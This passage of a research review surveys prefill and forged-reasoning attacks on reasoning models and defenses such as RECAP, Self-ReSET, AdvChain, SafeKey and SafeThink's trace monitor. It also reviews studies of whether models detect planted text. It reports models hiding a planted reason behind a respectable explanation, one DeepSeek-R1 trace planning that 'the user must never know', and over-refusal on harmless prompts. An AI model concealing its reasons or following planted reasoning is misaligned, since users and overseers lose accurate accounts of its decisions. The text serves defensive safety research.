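Zhang and colleagues tested RECAP as a rival to their own method, Self-ReSET, which trains a model to recover from unsafe traces that it wrote itself. Peng and colleagues had not yet released their code, so they rebuilt RECAP from the description, with the same 500-word traces, the same source model and the same share of 50%. They used different training prompts, a safe-or-unsafe reward and a different judge. The results for three models were:

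| Test | Qwen-7B, ordinary | Qwen-7B, RECAP | Llama-8B, ordinary | Llama-8B, RECAP | Qwen3-8B, ordinary | Qwen3-8B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.6 | 95.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| HarmBench | 86.1 | 86.9 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 89.0 | 84.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 74.9 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
| FORTRESS | 66.4 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| XSTest | 95.2 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

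The replication confirms that RECAP helps DeepSeek Llama-8B resist jailbreaks, but the gains of 5 points on WildJailbreak and 7 on FORTRESS are less than half of those that Peng and colleagues found. The gains are smaller partly because the baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning, was stronger and left RECAP less to improve. Zhang and colleagues trained the baseline with six passes through 1,500 harmful requests, while Peng and colleagues used one pass through 1,000.

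On Qwen3-8B, RECAP did not help against jailbreaks and slightly lowered most scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that reason better gain less from external traces, because those traces differ more from what the model would write itself. Three models are too few to establish this, and Peng and colleagues found large gains on Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues also used RECAP as a baseline, and researchers often put less effort into tuning a baseline than their own method.

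#### Traces from the same model

Zhang and colleagues also planted unsafe traces that the model under test had itself produced on WildJailbreak requests, cut to various lengths. On each model, the scores of all the training methods fit one fixed number of traces (131, 123 and 106), so the traces probably came from the model before any safety training. The safety scores, in percent, were:

| Model | 50 tokens, ordinary | 50 tokens, RECAP | 500 tokens, ordinary | 500 tokens, RECAP | Full trace, ordinary | Full trace, RECAP |
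|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 31.3 | 38.9 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Llama-8B | 52.8 | 72.4 | 22.0 | 45.5 | 22.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 60.4 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 40.6 |

These scores are far below the 98.7% that Peng and colleagues report, but the tests are not directly comparable. This test combined a planted trace with a jailbreak that disguised the request, and it used only requests that the untrained model had already reasoned about unsafely. In the table, RECAP clearly helped Llama-8B, helped Qwen-7B a little and made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B.

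Scores fell as the planted trace got longer. Llama-8B with RECAP scored 72.4% with 50 planted tokens but 40.7% with the full trace. Peng and colleagues saw no such fall when they replaced the whole trace on StrongREJECT, so recovery from a long trace seems to depend on how clearly harmful the request is. Models of this size can score higher on the full traces, where Self-ReSET reached between 39.7% and 81.1%.

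This is the closest available test of reasoning in a model's own style, but it isn't a tailored attack. The traces probably match how each model reasoned before training, not after, and they weren't written to exploit the habits that RECAP teaches.

RECAP also gave little protection against forged reasoning in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the published DeepSeek-R1 prompts from H-CoT, the early attack described in the section on forged reasoning. After RECAP, Qwen-7B gave safe answers to 2.0% of them, compared with 3.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and Llama-8B to 10.5%, compared with 1.0%. The harm in these prompts is hard to see, and a model trained with RECAP has to notice harm before it can turn back.

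### Limits of the evidence

The two groups used RECAP only on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Much larger reasoning models get far more reinforcement learning, and no published test shows whether adding RECAP would help them as much.

The automated judge is a smaller concern. In the earlier comparison with three human raters, the raters judged 92.8% of the RECAP model's answers safe and GPT-4o judged 93.6% safe, both about 11 points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority of the raters was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison also makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned to get high scores from Granite Guardian, the classifier that supplied the safety reward.

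A more important limit is that Peng and colleagues trained and tested only for safe final answers. RECAP penalizes a harmful plan in the trace only if it leads to a bad answer, but the plan can help anyone who can read it.

Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) make this objection to RECAP in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They measured how often a model's trace and final answer differed in safety. They counted a trace as safe if the model recognized the harm in at least one sentence and used this to refuse, stop or redirect, or if a classifier judged the whole trace safe. This definition is generous because a trace that describes the harmful task in detail and then stops would pass.

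Even so, in some models without RECAP training, planted reasoning greatly increased how often the trace and the answer differed in safety. On StrongREJECT, the rate for Gemma4-8B rose from 5.75% to 37.38% of responses, while 97.44% of its final answers remained safe. Nearly all the mismatches were unsafe traces followed by safe answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate rose only from 0% to 1.6%. Judged only by its answers, Gemma4-8B would have looked almost as safe as gpt-oss-20b.

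Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch between trace and answer to rewards that depend only on the answer, but the reward may not be the main cause. As evidence, they compared activations for harmful and harmless requests and found that the two differed more at the start of the final answer than at the start of the trace. But by the time a model begins its answer, it has a whole trace about the request to draw on, so some difference would appear under any reward. Two of the three models they examined this way, DeepSeek Llama-8B and Qwen-14B, were also trained to imitate R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own.

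## What other ways are there to bring a flawed trace back to a safe answer?

RECAP trains a model on flawed traces that other models wrote before training began. Self-ReSET uses unsafe traces that the model itself writes during training, and AdvChain has a teacher model write traces that go wrong and then recover. SafeKey and SafePath use no flawed traces and are meant to make the reasoning start safely. SafeThink leaves the model unchanged and interrupts its reasoning while it is answering.

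### Practice on the model's own failures

Self-ReSET adds a monitor and a store of failures to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes 16 outputs for each of 64 prompts.
2. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety classifier that labels text token by token, reads each trace.
3. If the classifier objects to two tokens in a row, the program cuts the trace at the first token it objected to. It stores the cut trace with the request.
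4. In later steps, the model continues from the stored traces and gets new prompts only when the store is empty.

Let lₖ be 1 if the classifier objects to the first k tokens of a trace, and 0 otherwise. The cut comes at

t* = min{k : lₖ = 1}

so the model has to recover from the point where the reasoning first goes wrong. The store holds 256 traces and drops the oldest when it is full. A trace that began from a stored failure never goes back in, which prevents errors from building on errors.

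The reward depends only on the final answer. It is 1 for a safe answer to a harmful request or a helpful, safe answer to a harmless one, and 0 for anything else. As in RECAP, training applies this reward only to the tokens that the model writes after the cut.

Zhang and colleagues checked the classifier against GPT-4o's judgments on 2,935 partial traces. Of the traces it flagged as unsafe, 94.2% were unsafe, and the researchers conclude that false alarms are rare. But about 88% of the sample was unsafe, so flagging every trace would have been right about 88% of the time. Their error counts imply that the classifier flagged about 30% of the safe traces and missed about 35% of the unsafe ones. The false alarms probably do little damage, because a model that continues from a safe trace usually answers safely, and the training algorithm discards any group of 16 outputs with identical rewards.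 The misses are more of a concern, because the model never trains on the failures that the classifier missed.

#### Why the source of the traces matters

A model's mistakes change during training. A fixed set of traces from another model doesn't reflect those changes, and it may contain reasoning that the model being trained would never write. Self-ReSET keeps a store of the model's recent failures, so the model trains on the mistakes it is currently making.

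The drawback is that the supply of failures shrinks as the model improves, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas RECAP's supply stays the same. An attacker can also plant reasoning that the model would almost never write, and a model trained only on its own failures may not have seen anything like it.

Self-ReSET should therefore help most when the model produces the flawed reasoning itself, for example after a disguised request. It might also help against an attacker who imitates the model's style, but nobody has tested it against the kind of tailored prefill that defeated gpt-oss.

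#### Results under planted traces

In the prefill test from the previous section, which combined disguised requests with the model's own unsafe traces, Self-ReSET had these safety scores, in percent, at different lengths of planted text:

| Model | Untrained, full trace | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | 750 tokens | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 8.4 | 74.8 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
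| Llama-8B | 13.0 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 65.0 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.8 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

Self-ReSET beat ordinary reinforcement learning and RECAP, the only two methods it was compared with, on every model at every length. The largest difference was on Qwen3-8B, which gave safe answers after 81.1% of full traces with Self-ReSET and 40.6% with either of the other methods. Qwen-7B still gave harmful answers to most requests once the planted text reached 500 tokens.

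The test favours Self-ReSET because the planted traces came from the model under test, as did Self-ReSET's training traces. Self-ReSET also differs from RECAP in where it cuts the traces and how often it replaces them. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time, so the whole advantage can't be attributed to the source of the traces.

The H-CoT prompts come closer to testing a model with another model's text, though the forged reasoning is in the prompt rather than in the trace. After Self-ReSET, Qwen-7B answered 23.5% of them safely and Llama-8B answered 37% safely. Both scores are well above those after RECAP, but most of these attacks still worked.

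Self-ReSET was trained only on undisguised requests, but without planted text it scored 91.3% to 95.1% on WildJailbreak, compared with 70.5% to 87.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, where the requests are direct, it scored slightly lower than ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen-7B, at 85.1% against 86.1%.

In one published example of recovery, the trained Llama-8B was given a puzzle that asked how to deceive a breathalyzer. It first wrote that the request was concerning, then that the user might be a student, and finally reconsidered and refused. Supposing that the user might be a student is the kind of excuse that Yong and Bach found in models that went on to comply.

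A training run on a model of this size took about 150 H100 GPU-hours, or 19 hours on a machine with eight H100s. Mathematical ability hardly changed, and the models still answered at least 96.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### Traces that go wrong and recover

A developer without the resources for reinforcement learning can fine-tune a model on examples of recovery. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 such examples by rewriting the data from STAR-1. In 800 of them, a teacher model inserted a passage that starts to justify a harmful request, followed by one that points out the mistake and returns to a refusal. In the other 200, the request is harmless, and the reasoning becomes too cautious and then corrects itself.

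If the original trace is c₁, …, cₙ and the insertion comes after step k, the new trace is

(c₁, …, cₖ, temptation, correction, cₖ₊₁, …, cₙ)

Fine-tuning raises the probability of this whole sequence, which includes

log P(temptation | x, c₁, …, cₖ) + log P(correction | x, c₁, …, cₖ, temptation)

AdvChain's loss has one term for the correction, which trains the model to recover, and another for the temptation, which makes the model more likely to write the flawed passage in the first place. RECAP and Self-ReSET avoid this side effect by leaving the flawed text out of the loss, and AdvChain could do the same by dropping the temptation term.

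The method responds to what Zhu and colleagues call the snowball effect, in which a small error grows as the reasoning continues. GPT-4o rated each step from 1 (safe) to 5 (clearly harmful) in traces by DeepSeek Qwen-7B and a version of it trained on STAR-1. The average began below 1.5 and often passed 4 by the end. However, the researchers had selected traces that began safely and led to a harmful answer, so some rise was inevitable, and the ratings don't measure how common such traces are.

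For the prefill test, a teacher model took 150 traces in which DeepSeek Qwen-7B had correctly refused and rewrote them so that they turned toward compliance. Each model then continued from the altered trace. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Training | DeepSeek Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.67 | 30.00 |
| STAR-1 | 54.67 | 12.67 |
| SafeChain | 44.00 | 14.00 |
| AdvChain | 9.33 | 8.67 |

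On the 7B model, AdvChain clearly did better than fine-tuning on flawless traces. On Qwen3-4B, its lead over STAR-1 is only six requests out of 150, which could be chance. The test traces also closely resemble the training examples, because a teacher model made both by inserting a harmful turn into a careful trace. A test using a weaker model's reasoning, which may be permissive from the first sentence, would differ more from the training examples.

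AdvChain added little over-refusal. The 7B model refused 18.0% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 16.8% before training and 42.0% after STAR-1. More examples of harmful temptation made the model safer, while more examples of excessive caution made it refuse less. Scores on AIME 2024 fell by about two points.

### A safer start to the trace

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose *SafeKey* uses no flawed traces, noticed that reasoning models usually begin by restating the request. The next sentence, which they call the key sentence, either raises a concern or starts on the task, and it often shows whether the answer will be safe.

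They then looked at 148 cases in which a disguised request had got past a model fine-tuned on STAR-1. When they showed the same model only its own restatement of the request, it judged safety correctly 80.4% of the time. Most of the restatements contained enough information to recognize the attack, but the model had not used it when deciding how to respond.

SafeKey adds two terms to the usual fine-tuning loss:

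L = L(language) + 0.2 × L(safety) + 0.2 × L(masked)

The safety term uses small classifiers that predict whether the request is harmful from the model's activations up to the key sentence. Training adjusts the model to make these predictions more accurate. The masked term hides the original request and trains the model to produce the key sentence from its restatement alone. Both terms start after 60% of training because adding them earlier interfered with ordinary learning. The classifiers are not needed after training.

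The prefill test used the first 20 tokens of 121 harmful responses from DeepSeek Llama-8B. GPT-4o rated the full output, including the trace, and the table gives the percentage that received the worst of five scores:

| Model | No added training | Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen-7B | 66.1 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek Llama-8B | 70.2 | 24.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek Qwen-14B | 48.8 | 18.2 | 7.4 |

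Nearly all of the improvement over STAR-1 came from the safety term. With that term alone, the three models scored 15.7%, 12.4% and 7.4%.

Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether the 20 tokens came from the trace or the final answer. If they came from the trace, the planted text would often end before the key sentence, and the model could still write that sentence itself. A planted trace of 200 words would usually contain a key sentence that already points toward compliance, so this test is weak evidence of how SafeKey would perform against a trace that long.

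The training also increased over-refusal. The 7B model gave a proper answer to 94.4% of harmless XSTest prompts before training, 77.2% after STAR-1 and 70.4% after SafeKey. The larger models' rates fell less, but SafeKey made over-refusal worse in all three models.

In the same paper, human readers found 19 harmful responses among 50 to WildJailbreak requests. As judges, GPT-4o caught 17 of them and Llama-Guard 3 caught 13. The sample is small, but Self-ReSET and AdvChain both used Llama-Guard 3 to score final answers, so their real rates of harmful answers may be higher than reported.

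SafePath, a 2025 method by Jeung and colleagues, also acts on the start of the trace. It uses a fixed eight-token opening, an instruction to think about safety first. A zero-shot version, which requires no training, prefills every trace with this opening.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* tested the zero-shot version on six models with JailbreakV-28K, a set of jailbreak prompts paired with images. The average attack success rate fell from 44.01% to 31.75%. In some published examples, the model wrote the safety opening and then carried on with the harmful task, so a reminder at the start evidently does little if nothing checks what the model writes next.

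### Interrupting the trace as it grows

SafeThink, the method the same paper proposes, does check. The paper came out in February 2026 and appeared at ICML later that year. According to the ICML summary, training for reasoning suppresses a model's safe behaviour but doesn't erase it, so a short reminder can restore it.

After each reasoning step, a separate safety model, Llama-Guard 3, scores the trace so far. If z₁, …, zₜ are the steps written so far, the score is

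rₜ = R(x, z₁, …, zₜ)

on a scale from −1 to 1. If rₜ is at least 0, the step stays. If it is lower, the program rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again, drawing up to three candidates.

The researchers chose 0 as the threshold after generating 20 responses to each of 500 jailbreak prompts. The share of safe responses rose steeply as the score approached 0 and then levelled off at about 90%, so a stricter threshold would have raised it little further.

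They chose the phrase by having GPT-4 suggest short corrections and testing how each one affected the next step. For a phrase s, they wanted

P( R ≥ 0 | x, trace, s ) to be high, and KL( π( · | x, trace, s) ‖ π( · | x, trace) ) to be low

The phrase should usually lead to a safe step while changing the model's normal behaviour as little as possible. Phrases that told the model to think again without mentioning safety rarely worked. Resampling without a phrase also failed. On three models, even the best of 20 attempts stayed below the threshold, whereas two attempts with the phrase were enough.

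#### Results on six multimodal models

All six test models are multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text. Hades, the second test in the table, hides harmful instructions in images. The researchers sampled three responses to each request and counted the attack as a success if GPT-4 found harmful content in the trace or the answer of any of them. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

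| Model | JailbreakV-28K, no defense | JailbreakV-28K, SafeThink | Hades, no defense | Hades, SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 50.62 | 10.36 | 69.07 | 5.65 |
| OpenVLThinker | 45.69 | 1.12 | 66.67 | 2.18 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 20.38 | 4.39 | 28.67 | 2.22 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.84 | 3.56 | 61.96 | 8.35 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.33 | 5.74 | 66.80 | 6.00 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 42.21 | 6.57 | 26.85 | 2.04 |

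The 1.12% for OpenVLThinker may be a misprint, since the paper's figures for each prompt type average about 2.3%. The discrepancy doesn't change the overall result. SafeThink lowered the six-model average on JailbreakV-28K to 5.30%, while emptying the trace with ZeroThink lowered it only to 31.09%.

SafeThink barely affected accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images. Accuracy went from 65.20% to 65.00% in the paper's main example, and from 63.51% to 63.46% on average across models. ZeroThink cut the average to 54.41%. SafeThink's effect was probably small because its monitor seldom interrupts on mathematics problems. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.3, the monitor interrupted more often and R1-Onevision's accuracy dropped to 61.4%. MathVista doesn't measure over-refusal, which would require harmless requests that sound dangerous. SafeThink added 0.1 to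 0.6 seconds to response times, which were already 7 to 9 seconds for most of the models.

#### The first few steps

The researchers also limited the interruptions to the first m steps of the trace and varied m for LlamaV-o1 on JailbreakV-28K, R1-Onevision on Hades, and OpenVLThinker on FigStep, another set of image attacks. In all three cases, attack success fell sharply within one to three steps, and allowing later interruptions reduced it only a little more.

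A monitor that stopped after three steps might miss more in a model like gpt-oss-20b, where the outcome developed over the whole trace.

In all of these tests, the models wrote the unsafe reasoning themselves in response to jailbreaks, so SafeThink could reject a bad step before others followed from it. With a planted trace, the early steps are already there when the monitor starts. The score also covers everything written so far, so harmful planted text might keep the score below the threshold even after the model has begun to recover. If the attacker plants the whole trace, there are no steps left for SafeThink to reject.

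Like attackers, SafeThink steers the model by adding a few words early in its trace, but the words are a safety reminder instead of a claim that the request is acceptable. The defense works because the provider, not the attacker, controls the text. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch off the monitor and use the original model, because SafeThink doesn't change its parameters. RECAP, Self-ReSET, AdvChain and SafeKey do change the parameters, so their protection stays in a downloaded model until someone trains it away.

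A provider could combine training with monitoring, but no published test shows how much SafeThink would add to a model trained with Self-ReSET or RECAP.

### The methods side by side

The tests in this table use different planted text, requests and judges, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. The "safe" and "harmful" figures are shares of responses in each test.

| Method | Source of flawed traces | Stage | Models | Test under tampering | Reported cost |
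|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Another model, fixed before training | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 8B and 14B, Qwen3-4B | 200 words from a weaker model: 98.1–99.7% safe | Longer outputs on some requests |
| Self-ReSET | The model itself, updated during training | Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek 7B and 8B, Qwen3-8B | Own full traces with disguised requests: 39.7–81.1% safe | About 150 H100 hours per run |
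| AdvChain | A teacher model | Fine-tuning | DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B, Qwen3 0.6B to 4B | Traces rewritten by a teacher: 8.7–9.3% harmful on two models | AIME 2024 scores about 2 points lower |
| SafeKey | None | Fine-tuning with two added terms | DeepSeek 7B, 8B and 14B | 20 tokens of a harmful response: 7.4–16.5% harmful | 14–24 points fewer XSTest prompts answered |
| SafePath, zero-shot | None | Start of each response | Six multimodal models | Jailbreaks only, no planted traces | MathVista accuracy 2.7 points lower |
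| SafeThink | None; it monitors the live trace | During each response | Six multimodal models | Jailbreaks only, no planted traces | 0.1–0.6 seconds per response, plus a safety model to run |

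## Can a model tell that its reasoning has been tampered with?

Models recognize planted text more often than they would by chance, but they miss much of it and rarely mention it unless asked. Their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

A model might notice that a passage in its reasoning is wrong, notice that someone else wrote it, or say so to the user. It can do some of these without the others. For example, a model can recover from bad reasoning without working out where it came from. RECAP rewards only a good final answer, so it gives a model no credit for recognizing or reporting planted text.

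### Following a planted reason without mentioning it

Hao and colleagues used the list requests described in the first section to test whether models would report the influence of planted reasoning. For each of the 50 requests, they planted a reason in the trace for leaving out one item that the models normally included, such as Einstein. The "extreme" reason was hatred of humans, and the "plausible" one was milder, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

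Each of three models answered every request 100 times with no planted reason and 100 times with each kind, which gave 45,000 answers. The researchers then asked why the item was missing. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. The results, in percent, were:

| Model | Item included, nothing planted | Item included, extreme | Item included, plausible | Reason disclosed, extreme | Reason disclosed, plausible |
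|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The planted reasons clearly changed the lists. Models rarely disclosed the extreme reason and usually gave a respectable explanation instead, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. A language model classified the explanations, and it agreed with the majority of three human readers on 93.6% of a sample of 500.

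Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. The paper describes the follow-up question in one place as going only to answers that left the item out, and in another as going to all 30,000 answers with a planted reason. If it went to all of them, many answers had no omission to explain. Among the answers that omitted the item, R1's disclosure rate would then be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%, for plausible reasons and still only about 7% for extreme ones.

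As a control, the researchers planted an obviously correct reason for leaving something out, for example that Newton did not live in the twentieth century. The models gave that reason at least 95% of the time. This shows that the judge can recognize a disclosed reason, but not that models normally consult their traces when they explain themselves, because a model can work out why Newton is missing without looking at the trace.

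#### Activations during the false explanations

Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it explained the omissions. They compared the activations with directions associated with three traits: sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), evil and dishonesty. For extreme reasons, the highest correlations for any list item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty. These are maximums over many items, so they overstate the typical correlation.

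A further test compared the strength of the sycophancy direction in three situations:

| Situation | Average over the explanation | Just before the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | +0.207 | −0.260 |
| Planted reason, disclosed | +0.291 | −0.291 |
| Planted reason, not disclosed | +0.370 | +0.250 |

The second column suggests that the model is already in a different state before it writes a false explanation. However, Qwen3-8B disclosed the extreme reason only about 50 times in 5,000 answers, and up to 24 of those came from a single request, so the middle row may reflect a few unusual requests. The researchers also did not test whether changing the activations would increase disclosure, so the direction may accompany false explanations without causing them.

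### Deception, or no record of who wrote the text?

Hao and colleagues say the models concealed the planted reason, and they cite two conversations with DeepSeek-R1 as examples of strategic concealment. In one, R1 recalled the hateful reason in its trace, planned a more academic explanation and added that "the user must never know." This is hard to read as anything but a plan to mislead. But the setup supplied much of the material for the plan, because the system prompt had told R1 that its thinking was private and the planted passage claimed that the choice was R1's own, not the user's.

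A simpler explanation is that a model has no record of which tokens it sampled, so it cannot directly detect an inserted passage.

This explains why a model might not report tampering, but it doesn't explain the low disclosure rates. To disclose the reason, a model only had to repeat what was in the trace, without knowing who wrote it. Under the researchers' written definition, a model that correctly said "someone else put that there" would not count as disclosing. Qwen3-235B also disclosed plausible reasons four times as often as extreme ones, although the researchers had planted both in the same way, so the content of the reason must have made the difference.

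Disclosure stayed between 3% and 20% when the researchers softened the hateful wording or replaced the hatred with a wish to deceive people, so profanity and hate speech don't explain the low rate either. In another conversation, they put the hateful reason in the system prompt instead of the trace. R1 attributed it to "the assistant's think section" rather than to its own decision, and still gave the user an unrelated historical explanation.

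The models may just be writing the kind of explanation that an assistant usually gives. Training makes a respectable reason much more likely than a hateful one, and a model can give a respectable reason without planning to deceive. The activation results fit this account better than deliberate deception, since they matched sycophancy more strongly than dishonesty. The R1 conversations show that a model can plan to conceal a reason under these instructions, but not that this happened in most of the 30,000 follow-ups. A more direct test would count the follow-up traces in which the model mentions the planted reason and then decides to withhold it.

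### How a model could recognize its own text

Even without a record of its sampling, a model can estimate how likely it would have been to write a passage. Let z be the passage, P(z) the probability that the model would have written it, Q(z) the probability that someone tampering with the trace would have planted it, and π the share of traces that contain planted text. Then

P(planted | z) = π Q(z) / [π Q(z) + (1 − π) P(z)]

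Suppose that 1% of traces contain planted text. If an attacker would be 1,000 times as likely as the model to write a particular passage, there is a 91% chance that the passage was planted. If both would be equally likely to write it, the chance stays at 1%, so a good imitation of the model's reasoning provides almost no evidence of tampering.

Models do react differently to their own writing. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the uncertainty, or entropy, of a model's next-token predictions,

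H = − Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Five chat models read answers written by themselves and by one another, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Part of the effect came from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and strengthening that signal made the model's next prediction less certain.

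A model also keeps the results of its earlier computation, which can indicate what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by forcing Claude models to answer with a random word and then asking whether they had meant to say it. The models usually called the word an accident. When the experimenters added the word's concept to the activations from before the answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Adding the concept after the answer had no such effect.

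G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to discuss, for example, any food it liked, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In some runs, they replaced the stored computation for the open-ended question with that for a question about one specific food. This made the model report planted text in an answer it had written freely. When they had planted an opening about that food, the same replacement made the model accept the opening as its own. In four of five topics, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell from at least 56% to below 1%. The verdict did not depend on the surprise signal. A model can therefore react to foreign text without being able to report it, and the report uses a separate comparison with what the model had intended.

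These tests involved single words and short answers on harmless topics. A reasoning trace hundreds of words long gives the model many more chances to detect a mismatch, but it may also replace the model's original intention with a new one.

### Warning the model about forged reasoning

If models overlook tampering only because they don't expect it, a warning should help. Ye and colleagues tested this after publishing their work on CoT Forgery, the attack that puts imitation reasoning in a user message. They added a system prompt telling the model to watch for manipulative user messages, especially ones containing spoofed reasoning. The attack success rates on ClearHarm were:

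| Model | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

A five-point fall is about nine of ClearHarm's 179 requests, so the warning had little effect on any of the models. The models often mentioned the warning in their traces but still failed to recognize the forgery, even though the role tags correctly marked it as part of the user's message. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models accepted the warning but could not identify the text it referred to.

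Ye and colleagues add that models sometimes point out a prefill, in their experience when the text is unusual or logically inconsistent. They see this as further evidence that models rely on style. A model has only the text as evidence of where it came from, whereas people can feel their own mouths moving when they speak.

### Tests of prefill awareness

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) define "prefill awareness" as a model's ability to distinguish its own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or changed. They used harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, to avoid testing reactions to harmful content. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same preference in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the other option and measured whether the model moved back toward its usual choice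 (resistance) and whether it answered "not me" when asked if all the earlier text was its own (detection).

Claude Opus 4.5 had the clearest results. With planted reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 67.6%, where 50% is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of planted passages the model flagged and the share of untouched ones it accepted. Since the model never flagged an untouched passage, it must have flagged about 35% of the planted ones:

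(35.2% + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%

Combining this with the published resistance rates gives the following breakdown:

| | Answered "not me" | Answered "me" |
|---|---|---|
| Moved away from the planted preference | 24% | 25% |
| Followed the planted preference | 11% | 40% |

In a quarter of the cases, Opus 4.5 recovered while accepting the planted text as its own. In another 11%, it identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway, and this rose to 28% when the researchers planted the start of the answer instead. Rewriting the planted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to detect it but hardly affected whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference.

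For Claude and other closed models, the planted "reasoning" was in a visible block with the native reasoning mode turned off, so the results may not carry over to real reasoning traces. The results also depended on the question asked, and with the most helpful prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the planted reasoning. Warning models before they answered increased detection and resistance, but also led them to disown more of their own text.

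#### Edited reasoning traces

Detection was weaker in experiments on the native traces of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Researchers told the models that someone might have changed their thoughts, then edited traces for mathematics problems and asked whether they had been modified. When the researchers replaced one sentence with "I'm a pirate!", R1 reported a change 42.2% of the time and gpt-oss-120b only 1.4%. When they used a paraphrase instead, both models identified the replaced sentence at about chance level.

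R1 was better at spotting text that conflicted with its instructions. In one test, researchers used a system prompt to instruct R1 to give harmful medical advice and point out any tampering, then inserted a reminder to be ethical and accurate. R1 flagged the reminder as foreign in 38% of cases, and the share of harmful answers fell only from 100% to 92%. Detection can therefore also reduce safety, since a model with bad aims might reject a correction such as the one SafeThink inserts.

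#### Harmful answers that models accept as their own

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) gave ten open-weight models harmful requests and prefilled the start of the answer, not the reasoning trace. They then asked the models whether they had intended the answer or given it by accident. Where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the resulting answers.

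The researchers measure recognition by the gap

Δ = P(claims the answer | no prefill) − P(claims the answer | prefill)

The gap was largest for Qwen3-14B, at 74.1 points, and small or negative for models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognizes its own writing, because the answers were usually refusals without a prefill and harmful with one. A model could therefore have a large gap just by disowning anything harmful.

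Two further results suggest that this is much of what happened. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, the three larger Qwen3 models almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. They could call an answer accidental and still answer no to this question. Removing the refusal direction from models' parameters also brought the gap close to zero, although removing a random direction often reduced it too.

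Training models to answer the intention question correctly made them more accurate on that question but not on the tampering question. It also made most of the models more vulnerable to prefill attacks, so being able to identify a harmful answer as unintended afterward evidently doesn't stop a model from writing it.

### What detection does to a safety test

Researchers often plant bad reasoning to find out how a model would behave if its own reasoning went wrong. But a model that recognizes the planted passage as foreign may answer safely only because it recognized it. If the model made the same mistake itself, it would not have that cue and might go on to give a harmful answer.

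Let d be the share of planted passages that the model detects, s₁ the share of safe answers when it detects them, and s₀ the share when it does not. The test measures

S = d × s₁ + (1 − d) × s₀

but s₀ is usually the better guide to recovery from the model's own mistakes. The same calculation works for resistance in the preference test. Opus 4.5 resisted about 67% of the planted reasoning that it detected and 39% of the rest, for an overall rate of 49%. If detection caused the whole difference, the test overstated ordinary recovery by about 10 percentage points.

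Detection may not have caused all of the resistance. The most unusual passages could have been both the easiest to detect and the easiest to resist. The researchers also asked about authorship after the model had responded, so a model that had just departed from the earlier text might have inferred from this that the text was not its own. Across all models and kinds of planted text, detection and resistance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08.

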